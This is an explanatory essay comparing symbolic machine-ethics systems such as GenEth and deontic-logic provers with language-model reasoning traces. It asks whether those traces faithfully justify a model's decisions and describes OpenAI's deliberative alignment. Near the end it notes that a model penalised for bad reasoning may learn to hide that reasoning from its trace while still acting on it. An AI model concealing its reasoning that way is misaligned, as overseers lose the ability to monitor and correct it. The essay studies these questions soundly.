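# Whether natural-language reasoning traces give the justifications machine ethics sought

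## What did machine ethics ask for, and how does justifying a decision differ from explaining it?

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and philosophy that studies how to build machines that treat people in ethically acceptable ways. It took its name and shape in the mid-2000s. Earlier work in computer ethics had dealt mostly with how people use computers, while the new field dealt with what machines do without a person controlling them. Several of its founders wanted a machine to be able to show why an act was right, as well as to behave well.

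The early attempts at this were symbolic ethical reasoners, programs that derive ethical verdicts from encoded principles and facts by fixed rules of inference. Many language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write out reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. When a request is doubtful, the model often cites a written rule in its reasoning, applies it to the request and concludes that it should help or refuse. This at least resembles what the founders of machine ethics had in mind. Whether such reasoning justifies the decision depends on what a justification is, and a justification is easy to confuse with an explanation.

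### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor classified ethical agents into four kinds, a scheme the field still uses, and Moor (2007) restated it with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right sum or a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, which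 act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", because he thought full agents were too remote a goal and implicit agents too modest.

In his definitions, Moor mentions justification only for the full ethical agent, which "in many cases can provide some justification" for its judgments. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a short popular summary, makes justification the distinguishing feature of full agents, which make moral judgments and justify them, while explicit agents reason about ethics. Yet Moor also relies mainly on justification to test whether an explicit agent is any good. He writes that one could compare the robot's decisions with human ones, but people disagree about ethics and the standards are fuzzy. He finds it more convincing to ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. If they were as persuasive as a good human decision-maker's, that would establish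 the robot's competence inductively, and only for that area of decisions.

The test suited the machines Moor had in mind. His 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* suggested that the best way to give a robot ethical knowledge might be old-fashioned AI, a program with a large script for selecting relevant information and processing it into a judgment. In such a program, the steps that produce the verdict can also be used to justify it. The test is weaker for a machine that reaches its verdict by one process and writes its justification by another, because the justification could be persuasive whatever the verdict was based on. Moor also distinguished competence from the right to decide. A robot may be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, but that person may still have good reason to want to choose it herself.

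*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) points out that "ethical" has two meanings in this scheme. An implicit agent is ethical in that it behaves acceptably, while an explicit agent is ethical in that it works on ethical questions, though it might do so badly. Cave and colleagues therefore distinguish ethically aligned machines from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. They count any processing that leads to a conclusion as reasoning, but the ethical problem has to be hard enough. A monitor that infers a patient's blood sugar from a camera and offers insulin above a fixed level has solved a difficult factual problem but a trivial ethical one. A care robot deciding when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respecting her wishes faces a real ethical problem. For Cave and colleagues, machine ethics in the narrow sense builds the capacity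 to reason as a means to better-aligned behaviour. Some of the founders also valued that capacity because it would let the machine offer reasons to people who asked for them.

### The Andersons' case for explicit principles

In 2007, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argued that nobody would or should accept a machine as an ethical agent unless it could explain why an action is right or wrong by citing a principle it represents explicitly. They granted that a machine without principles could make correct ethical judgments, because a programmer could build in the right responses or the machine could learn them. They objected that such a machine, which in Kant's terms acts in accordance with duty but cannot act from duty, has nothing to appeal to when someone questions its judgments.

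The Andersons also had practical reasons for wanting principles. They argued that people will doubt that machines can behave ethically, so the ethical part of any machine that affects human lives has to be transparent, and principles that seem reasonable to people provide that transparency. Unlike a set of programmed responses, a principle can also determine what to do in situations the builders never anticipated. Principles also help people revise an ethical view, because someone with a principle can pick out which differences between two similar cases matter. The Andersons took this last point from Marcello Guarini, who worked on neural-network models of moral judgment.

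A common objection was that nothing without consciousness and free will can be a moral agent. The Andersons replied that this confuses doing the right thing with being responsible for it. Praise and blame may well presuppose intentions and free will, but in their view doing the correct act and justifying it do not. They required only that the machine act correctly and be able to cite an acceptable principle that it is following. Following the cited principle is almost automatic for a program that derives its verdicts from stored principles, but not for a language model, because of how it produces text.

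### What a language model writes

A language model is a large mathematical function, fitted to an enormous body of text, that takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and it means that asking the same question twice can produce two different texts. Resampling means running the same model on the same input several times and comparing the outputs, which gives a simple measure of how stable they are.

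A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes to work out its answer before giving it. Providers, the companies that train and offer these models, have trained recent ones to write long traces because this improves results on hard problems. Some products show the user a reasoning summary instead of the trace, a shorter text that a second model usually writes. Providers also train or instruct their models to follow a policy, a set of written rules about what to help with and what to refuse, so policy language appears in traces.

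Let *q* be the request, *r* the trace and *a* the answer. The model draws *r* from P(*r* | *q*) and then draws *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *r*). The trace can therefore change the answer, but the formula does not guarantee that it does. P(*a* | *q*, *r*) may be almost the same for every trace the model is likely to write, in which case the answer depends almost entirely on the request. Even when the trace does change the answer, the words that change it may not be the ones that cite the rule. Researchers use the term faithfulness for the degree to which a trace reports what determined the model's answer, and only experiments can measure it.

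### Motivating, explanatory and normative reasons

Philosophers of action have long distinguished the reasons someone could give for an action from the reasons that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three uses of "reason". A normative reason favours an action, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge it. A motivating reason is one for which somebody acts, something that in her own eyes counts in favour of the action. An explanatory reason makes the action intelligible, even if it neither favours the action nor moved the person. In Shakespeare's play, Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which he believes but is false. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies the killing.

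The encyclopedia also gives an institutional example, in which a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. If the government acted for that reason, the same consideration both justifies the tax and motivated it. If it acted because several ministers had invested in a maker of low-sugar drinks, the obesity argument is just as good, but it doesn't explain why the government introduced the tax.

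One normative reason can also outweigh another. You have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but you may have a stronger reason to keep quiet if it will embarrass someone. So a justification can cite a true and relevant reason and still fail because it omits a stronger one. Philosophers also disagree about cases of ignorance, such as a host who serves a cake without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Objectivists say that only the facts count, so the host was not justified. Perspectivists say that a person's reasons depend on what she knows and believes, so the host may have been justified. A bank is in the host's position when it turns down a customer over a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. On either view, the customer needs the record corrected and the decision made again, which is one reason to count a way to challenge decisions about people as part of justifying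 them.

Here, an explanation is an account of what produced a decision. A justification is an account of why the decision was right, or at least permitted, under a standard the decider may properly apply.

### A refused loan, four ways

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, work with the example of a lender whose statistical model scores each application for the risk of default. The lender refuses when the score passes a cut-off. One of their applicants earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice recently. SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into a contribution from each input, accounts for her score like this:

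0.4 (baseline) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The application fails at a cut-off of 0.6, and two recent defaults contributed most to that result. This is quite a good explanation, but it has no bearing on whether 0.6 is a fair cut-off, or whether the lender may hold the defaults against the applicant when a short illness caused them.

A few changes to the case separate explanation from justification completely. Suppose the lender has a published policy of refusing any loan that would take an applicant's debts above 45 percent of her income, so that borrowers do not take on more debt than they can afford, and its statistical model has picked up a pattern in postcodes, which track ethnicity in this city. The applicant, who is the affected person here, receives a letter that gives one reason.

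| Version | Debts as a share of income | What drove the refusal | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained but unjustified | 30% | Postcode | Postcode |
| Justified but misexplained | 52% | Postcode | Debts above the 45% limit |
| Explained and justified | 52% | Debts above the 45% limit | Debts above the 45% limit |
| Neither | 30% | Postcode | Debts above the 45% limit |

Institutions do sometimes make decisions that are easy to explain but have no proper standard behind them. Tajouri and colleagues describe the system that France used until 2018 to assign school-leavers to universities. In crowded subjects such as medicine, law and psychology, it often drew lots between candidates of equal merit. Anyone can understand a lottery, but in December 2017 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, found that this one had no legal basis, and the ministry replaced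 the system.

The misexplained refusal is harder to judge. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* contains a parallel case, in which Lancelot supports a campaign to save the rainforest because he hopes to win Guinevere. There may be excellent reasons to support the campaign, but they play no part in why he does it. Similarly, the lender should have refused under its own policy, and the letter gives a sound reason for refusing, but that reason played no part in the decision. The fault shows up in other applications. A neighbour with debts of 30 percent is refused as well. The letter also appeared to offer the applicant recourse, meaning a change she could make that would alter the decision, but she may pay her debts down to 44 percent, apply again and be refused again.

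The letter has the same wording in three of the four versions. The applicant can use her payslips and bank statements to check whether her debts exceed the limit, and so detect the version in which the letter's claim about them is false. But her records can't show whether her debts were the actual reason for the refusal. To find that out, somebody has to examine the system, or at least see how it treats other people. The reader of a reasoning trace that quotes a policy and concludes with a refusal has the same problem. She can check the argument against the rule and the facts, but even if the argument is flawless, something else in her request could have produced the refusal.

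### Whom a justification has to satisfy

Tajouri and colleagues describe an explanation as a factual account of how a decision was made, intended to help people understand it. They describe a justification as giving reasons to regard the decision as legitimate that the affected person can find reasonable. They discuss 2021 work on contesting algorithmic decisions by Hénin and Le Métayer, who also distinguish the two. Hénin and Le Métayer treat explanations as descriptive and intrinsic to the system, and justifications as normative and extrinsic, because judging an outcome to be good requires a reference outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues do not require an outside reference. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, they hold that a justification seeks the recipient's reasoned agreement and succeeds when she comes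 to see the decision as legitimate, even if it goes against her.

Their own cases suggest that agreement is a poor guide to whether a justification is good. They imagine a company that uses software to reject job applicants from outside a rich neighbourhood and explains that it hires locally to strengthen the community. Plenty of people would accept that reason, even though it may be a cover for discrimination. People may also reject a reason that is lawful. The designers of Parcoursup, the French platform that replaced the lotteries, regard it as fully compliant with the law. Rejected applicants object mainly because they believe good students deserve the course they want, and regional education authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year. Hénin and Le Métayer seem to be right that without a standard outside the exchange, nobody can tell a good justification from successful persuasion.

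Which standard that should be is a question of political philosophy. One answer, from 2018 work by Reuben Binns that Tajouri and colleagues report, uses the idea of public reason from John Rawls and Habermas. On this view, those who use algorithms to make decisions about people owe justifications based on standards of evidence and value that all members of a democratic society could reasonably accept, and they may face sanctions if the justifications are inadequate. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) criticise explanations such as "with a higher income you would have got the loan" because they risk misleading the public about a model's normative features. They want the goals behind a system's design to be public so that people can judge its decisions by them.

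Malgieri (2021), in *“Just” Algorithms*, argues that the organisation running a system should have to prove, in a justification statement, that the system is not unfair, discriminatory, obscure or unlawful. Malgieri holds that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires this through its general principles, its provisions on contesting automated decisions and its impact assessments. Tajouri and colleagues find no explicit requirement of justification in the regulation, which is compatible with Malgieri's reading because Malgieri infers the duty from several provisions together. Moerel and Storm (2018), in *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, report that scholars disagree even about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. But the justification Malgieri describes is for the system as a whole. A lender could prove that its model is lawful and fair across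 all applicants and still owe an individual applicant a reason for refusing her.

Some philosophers would stop asking for explanation for these purposes. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that we should ask for an algorithm's capacity to help people understand why its decision is correct, rather than openness about its inner workings, because that capacity serves fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions. Tajouri and colleagues also allow a justification to appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design, if the outcome complies with it. On either view, the misexplained letter might be acceptable. This has some appeal for a single decision, because the refusal was correct and the applicant now knows why it was correct. It is much less appealing when one system decides thousands of cases, because the reason in the letter gives no grounds for expecting the next decision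 to be correct.

### Reasons that someone can check

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider the person who has to act on a machine's advice. In their example, Herbert, a human-resources manager, has placed an applicant called April among his top three, but the company's software leaves her out. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's profile tend to leave for better jobs very quickly. Without the software's reasons, Herbert cannot tell which, and whatever he decides is arbitrary.

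They argue that he needs the system's motivating reasons. By this they mean only information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without implying that the software is aware of anything. An explanation in these terms may leave out minor factors, but it must cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation and must not cite confabulations.

If Herbert knows the system's real reasons, he can look for two sorts of mistake. Baum and colleagues call it a disagreement of fact when he and the system represent the world differently, for instance about how much experience April has. In a disagreement of relation, they accept the same facts but differ over what those facts count for. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as evidence against April's integrity, or as both. If Herbert learns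 only that the system would have recommended her but for the bribe, he can't tell how it treated the bribe, and he may agree with one of these uses and reject the other. To check a stated reason, he also needs to know its role and its weight.

In 2022 Baum and colleagues saw serious obstacles to getting such reasons out of a neural network. The network might have no decision process of the relevant kind, or people might be unable to access or understand that process. A reasoning trace lists considerations in plain language and often shows how they bear on each other, but it gets around these obstacles only to the extent that it is faithful.

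Checking the reasons for a decision is of limited use to someone who cannot act on the result. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, observe that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. In a dialogue from Tajouri and colleagues, a refused loan applicant objects that her defaults came from a short illness and that she has since repaid everything. The lender's system replies that its rule generalises from expert knowledge, that her case may be an exception, and that a review is possible. In another dialogue, the lender upholds its decision, saying that fairness requires it to apply the same debt limit to every applicant. Both replies can be proper, and each commits the lender to treating other applicants the same way. An exception for illness should be open to the next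 applicant who has been ill, and a universal debt limit must also apply to the lender's favourite customers.

Together, these sources support a working list of five things that an accountable justification needs. The list is this report's own, and none of the sources contains it in this form.

1. Basis: the stated reasons produced the decision, as Baum and colleagues require when they rule out confabulation and as the Andersons did when they asked for a principle that the machine is following.
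2. Validity: the decision follows from the stated reasons and the facts, with no mistake about what is true or about what it counts for.
3. Authority: the people under the rule can know it, and the decider may properly apply it to them, which is where the publicity that Loi and colleagues call for and the public reason in Binns's account come in.
4. Consistency: like cases get like reasons, as the Andersons expected of a machine with principles and as the lender promises when it holds every applicant to one limit.
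5. Contestability: someone must reply to a challenge and can change the decision if the challenge succeeds, an obligation that Malgieri places on the organisation running the system.

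## What did a symbolic ethical reasoner offer as a justification?

The Andersons later built the kind of system they had called for. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that works out an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. A machine can then use the principle to rank its possible actions and cite the principle when someone asks why it acted.

### GenEth: a principle learned from cases

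An ethicist first gives the program a dilemma with two possible actions. In the paper's main example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car's automated system must either take over or leave the driver in control. The ethicist scores each action on each ethically relevant feature with a whole number, positive if the action has the feature and negative if it lacks it. Each feature comes with a duty to increase or reduce it.

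In one case the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist judges that the system should take control.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

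The program stores the differences, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), as a positive example of one action being preferable to another, and the reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as a negative example. It then applies inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. It starts with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other, and raises the minimum differences the rule requires until the rule covers no negative example. If this leaves a positive example uncovered, the program adds another clause to cover it.

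Six driving cases produced the following principle, in which Δ stands for the difference between two actions on a duty. The first action is preferable if at least one line holds:

- Δ lane ≥ 1
- Δ collision ≥ 1
- Δ harm ≥ 1
- Δ speed ≥ 1 and Δ harm ≥ −1
- Δ lane ≥ −1, Δ autonomy ≥ −1, Δ speed ≥ −1 and Δ harm ≥ −1

For the drifting driver, the lane difference is 2, so the first line ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone. No line supports the reverse ranking, so taking control is the preferred action.

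The program also links each clause to the cases that support it. For example, it links the clause on imminent harm to a case in which a driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not braked, and to another in which a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The system should take control from the first driver but not the second, and the same clause decides both cases. To make sure that like cases get like reasons, the program detects a contradiction when two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist then has to find a feature that distinguishes the cases or score an existing feature more finely.

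A reader can therefore check the scores, the subtraction, the clause and the precedents, and can also try the principle on a new case. Suppose the system could save a pedestrian by swerving out of the lane against the driver's wishes. Swerving is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on both lane and autonomy. The harm clause therefore ranks swerving above staying in the lane, but the lane clause ranks staying above swerving. Because the two rankings contradict each other, the principle doesn't settle a case that most people would find easy. This gap is at least easy to find, because the whole principle fits on five lines. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle.

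To test the principles, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: driving, reminding patients about medication, search and rescue, and whether to press a patient who has refused treatment. They chose the same action as the program in 123 of 140 answers, about 88 percent. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the program had learned from 60 percent of the cases in the test, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85 percent. On every question, a majority of the five agreed with the program. Moor had wanted people to assess a machine's justifications, but this test compared only the choices, so an ethicist could have agreed with all 28 verdicts and still rejected the principles behind them.

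### Deontic logic: a proof that an act is permitted

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed a stricter standard, which lets a robot perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen. Engineers write the code in a deontic logic, which has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. They add general truths about time and events, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of a hospital. A program called a theorem prover then searches for a proof that the action is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted the proofs in natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue, because hardly anyone can read the proofs that many automated provers produce.

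Their example takes place in an intensive care unit. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is likely to recover, and Robot 2 looks after a patient in great pain who needs an expensive drug. Robot 1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people. Robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that Robot 1 continues the life support and Robot 2 doesn't delay the drug. The prover tests whether each of four ethical codes guarantees this outcome.

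| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | Robot 1 ends the life support | No |
| J* | As J, and Robot 2 delays the drug | No |
| O | Robot 2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | As O, and Robot 1 does not end the life support | Yes |

The derivation from O* is short. O* obliges Robot 1 not to end the life support, and it includes O, which obliges Robot 2 not to delay the drug. The robots meet their obligations, so neither act occurs, which is by definition the best outcome. Code O alone fails the test, even though its one rule is good, because it has no rule for Robot 1 and so the prover cannot exclude the killing.

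Anyone who can follow the logic, or who has a proof-checking program, can confirm that each line follows from earlier ones and see which premises the conclusion needs. Those premises include the code itself and Bringsjord and colleagues' assumption that the robots do what the code obliges them to do. Given code J, the same prover would produce an equally valid proof that Robot 1 ought to kill its patient. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this. They express no preference between ethical theories and leave the choice of code to human overseers.

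They use a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 to show that the choice of logic matters too. In their example, *s* means that Jones, a surgeon, performs a lifesaving operation, and *t* means that he tells the patient he will.

1. Ought(*s*): Jones ought to operate.
2. Ought(*s* → *t*): it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬*s* → Ought(¬*t*): if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
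4. ¬*s*: he does not operate.

The situation is realistic, but in standard deontic logic lines 1 and 2 together yield Ought(*t*), lines 3 and 4 yield Ought(¬*t*), and an axiom rules out having both. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover given these lines could derive that any act is obligatory. Bringsjord and colleagues raised the problem themselves, because robots will work alongside people who neglect their duties. Some deontic logics can handle such cases, and the group was trying to adapt and mechanise them.

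### Automating the doctrine of double effect

Members of the same group later automated a principle with a good deal more structure. The doctrine of double effect permits some acts that have both good and bad effects. In the version that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, implemented, an act must meet four conditions:

1. The ethical code does not forbid it.
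2. Its benefits exceed its harms by a set margin.
3. The agent intends a good effect and none of the bad ones.
4. The harm is not the means to the good.

They tried it on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. The agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person, or, in the other version, push that person in front of the trolley to stop it. Both acts meet the first three conditions. To test the fourth, the program removes every statement about the things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. Switching would save the two people even if nobody were on the side track, so the death is a side effect. Pushing saves them only if there is someone to push, so the death is the means and the program rejects the push. The two descriptions contained 39 and 38 formulae, and checking the conditions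 on permission, intention and means took about a second in total.

A reader can see exactly which condition the push fails and argue about whether it is a good one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord decided other parts of the verdict themselves. They supplied the duty to save the two people as a premise, though they would have preferred the program to derive it. They also set aside a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, because reasoning about such hypotheticals is hard to automate.

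Applying the doctrine also requires knowing what the system intends. Suppose two self-driving cars each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and aims to do so when it can. The acts look the same, but the doctrine permits only one of them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a system whose workings are closed to inspection. Such a system could state its intentions in words, but the verifier would have to rely on its honesty. Reasoning traces have the same problem. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that researchers had also used the same logic to model weakness of will and virtue ethics.

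### Arguments that attack one another

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) argue in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* that a chain of deductions may be transparent to some people but will "forever remain opaque to others". So they used formal argumentation, in which a program builds arguments for and against each option and works out which ones hold up against the others.

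They applied it to a robot that helps an elderly person. The robot ranks its actions by a principle like those GenEth learns, and this principle has ten clauses and seven duties. By their account, the existing robot had an explicit principle but still could not explain why it took an action, because much of the knowledge it used was implicit.

In their example, the robot has reminded the patient to take her medication and she has refused. Its options include warning her that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer at once, recharging, and going back to waiting for tasks. Compared with recharging, warning scores 2 better on avoiding harm to the patient, 1 worse on keeping the robot ready, 1 worse on respecting her autonomy, and the same on doing her good. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better on harm and not too much worse on certain other duties.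 Warning meets these conditions, so the program constructs an argument that attacks the argument for recharging. No argument attacks the argument for warning, which also ranks above notifying at once because it prevents as much harm and intrudes less on her autonomy.

Liao and colleagues treat justification and explanation as separate steps. An action is justified if the argument for it belongs to a set of arguments that do not conflict with one another and that together defeat every attack from outside the set. The explanation then gives the reason the action is or is not justified. Warning is justified because nothing attacks it. Recharging is not, because in this case avoiding harm to the patient takes priority over keeping the robot ready. The explanation omits the duty to do the patient good, on which the two actions tie. A reader can therefore ask about a rejected option and see which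 argument defeated it.

They also prove that the justified actions are exactly the ones the robot's principle can rank first. The reasons therefore match the ranking the robot acts on, unlike those in the lender's misleading letter. But calling an action justified adds no independent check. If an ethicist scored an action wrongly, or the principle is bad, the wrong action will count as justified.

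The facts can also be disputed. In the example, the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and fully charged. The program has a rule that a "fully charged" reading excludes a low battery only if the battery is working normally. The battery is faulty, so the program accepts that it is low.

### "So what is there to prove?"

In the 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis asks what remains to be verified in systems like these ("So what is there to prove?"). Most of them combine an ethical encoding (a set of rules or values) with a mechanism that applies it. In theory, the stakeholders can look at the encoding and approve it as a statement of their values.

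Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program of their own that went wrong. It controlled a smart home and followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one, however large the benefit. Its seemingly harmless encoding gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People could leave the house if the home tried to evacuate them and they could see, which at night required the lights. When a fire broke out at night in the model, the home did not evacuate them. People could not have got out without the lights, so having the lights on counted as a bad effect that caused a good one, and the doctrine ruled it out.

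The program applied the doctrine correctly to an encoding in which many people would have seen nothing wrong. Dennis and Fisher say they had not fully grasped the doctrine's conditions themselves. The encoding they print also breaks another condition, which they do not mention. The doctrine forbids intending anything bad, and the encoding lists the lights being on as an intended effect. The team could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which removes it from the causal chain to safety.

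They propose two kinds of check. The first tests whether the mechanism applies its theory correctly. For a robot that ranked its tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, they went through every possible ranking of two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. The second kind tests the rules against situations with a known right answer. For example, a home should evacuate in any fire, by day or night, and an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing should use a public road only if no empty field is available. The second kind would catch the smart home's mistake, but it needs someone who already knows the right answer, so it helps least in real dilemmas.

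More complicated rules leave more room for such mistakes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) points out that even a fairly simple case study by the Andersons and a colleague divides the options into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features. The driving principle came from six cases, and the hospital proof covers two robots with one questionable act each. Bringsjord and colleagues had already responded to such concerns in 2006, saying that provers could handle sets of around four million formulae fast enough and that each new logic was easier to implement than the last. Their response addresses computing speed better than it addresses who will write the formulae correctly.

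The description of the situation can also be wrong. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, imagine a program deciding whether soldiers may blow up a building. One drone reports that the building is empty. Another has a bug and reports that someone is both inside and not inside. A soldier's radar then shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a repair, the second drone reports that they are civilians and that the supposed weapon is a car engine. The program weighs these reports and concludes that the explosion is impermissible under the doctrine of double effect. Without the last report, it would have reasoned as if the two people were attackers.

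The paper implements only part of the scenario and concedes that it assumes machines can perceive more than they can. It defends this by saying that others will build the perception systems and that logic takes over once the data have been turned into formulae. It responds to the complaint that people must write the system's knowledge by hand with two plans for future work, suggesting that existing databases could supply some of the knowledge and that automated reasoning might generate more.

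### Where the premises come from

GenEth's premises are the judgments of ethicists. The Andersons defended this reliance by appealing to "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument and that irrelevant details can sway it. They also argue that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, though they admit in a footnote that the survey they cite dealt with ethicists' behaviour. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, cite better evidence from several studies in which professional ethicists' judgments were as open to bias as those of lay people. If so, agreement of 88 percent or even 100 percent would show that a program had captured what ethicists think, but they could all be making the same mistake.

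The Andersons argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim respond that a machine may have to act anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons' restriction keeps machines away from the most disputed questions, but it doesn't protect against errors that ethicists share.

Hooker and Kim's objection to the scoring is less convincing. They imagine a company that sends a manager to prison on false testimony because doing so will raise its share price and benefit 10,000 people. To forbid this, they say, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. That would be a serious problem for a program that added up its scores, but GenEth compares duties one at a time, and its clauses can set a minimum for autonomy that no gain in other duties can offset.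 An ethicist would still have to supply the case that teaches the program to set that minimum.

Kim and colleagues instead derive rules from the idea that reasons must be consistent. Someone may act on a set of reasons only if she can rationally believe that her plan would still work if everyone with the same reasons did the same. A thief who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because if everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it. No ethicist has to judge the case, but the argument depends on a fact about how shops would respond. Kim and colleagues accept this and leave such facts to observation and machine learning.

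The test also needs a true statement of the agent's reasons. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who uses his siren without an emergency because heavy traffic will make him late for a meeting with his boss. His plan passes when stated that narrowly, because the circumstances are so rare that he could get away with it even if every driver did the same. If his real reason is that being on time is important, the plan fails, because the city would crack down on drivers who used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true of the driver's reasoning. A theorem prover can test either version, but someone has to find out which one he was acting on.

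## How does a language model come to cite a written policy in its reasoning?

A reasoning model may cite and apply a policy in its trace because its provider trained it to. The policy often isn't in the prompt, whereas a theorem prover works from rules that somebody has typed into it. This kind of training goes back to December 2024, when OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described teaching a model the text of its safety policies and training it to reason about them before answering.

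Older training methods used written rules less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model makes the comparisons using written principles. In both methods, as OpenAI points out, the rules only help to label the examples, so the model has to infer the rules from the labels. OpenAI said that models could be tricked and refused harmless requests because they had to learn the rules this way and had no time to think before answering.

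### How deliberative alignment works

The training has five steps.

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model requests sorted into categories, with the policy for the relevant category in the prompt. The model writes traces that refer to the policy, followed by answers.
3. A second model, the judge, also has the policy. It scores these examples, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
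4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the examples and fine-tunes the model on what is left, which means training it to reproduce each trace and answer when it sees only the request.
5. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to more requests, the judge scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Let *s* be the policy text, which people write, and let *q*, *r* and *a* be the request, trace and answer as before. In step 2 the model generates all the traces and answers by sampling from P(*r*, *a* | *s*, *q*). Fine-tuning then raises P(*r*, *a* | *q*) for the examples that passed the judge. This technique, called context distillation, trains the model to write without the policy what it earlier wrote with the policy in its context.

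How reliably a model learns to cite its policy seems to depend partly on how the judge selects the training examples. A forum commenter, williawa, reports from unpublished experiments that unfiltered traces mentioned the relevant part of the policy 80 to 90 percent of the time, and so did a model trained on them. When that model moved from single questions to longer conversations, its rate could drop to about 50 percent, while the rate for a model trained on filtered traces stayed near 90 percent.

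### What the judge reads

In the filtering step, the judge reads both the trace and the answer. In reinforcement learning, it reads only the request and the final answer, according to *deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. OpenAI's announcement does not specify whether the judge sees the trace at this second stage, though the introduction to the full paper calls the stage "outcome-based". BlueDot explains that the trace is hidden because a model that loses reward for bad reasoning may learn to keep that reasoning out of the trace and still act on it.

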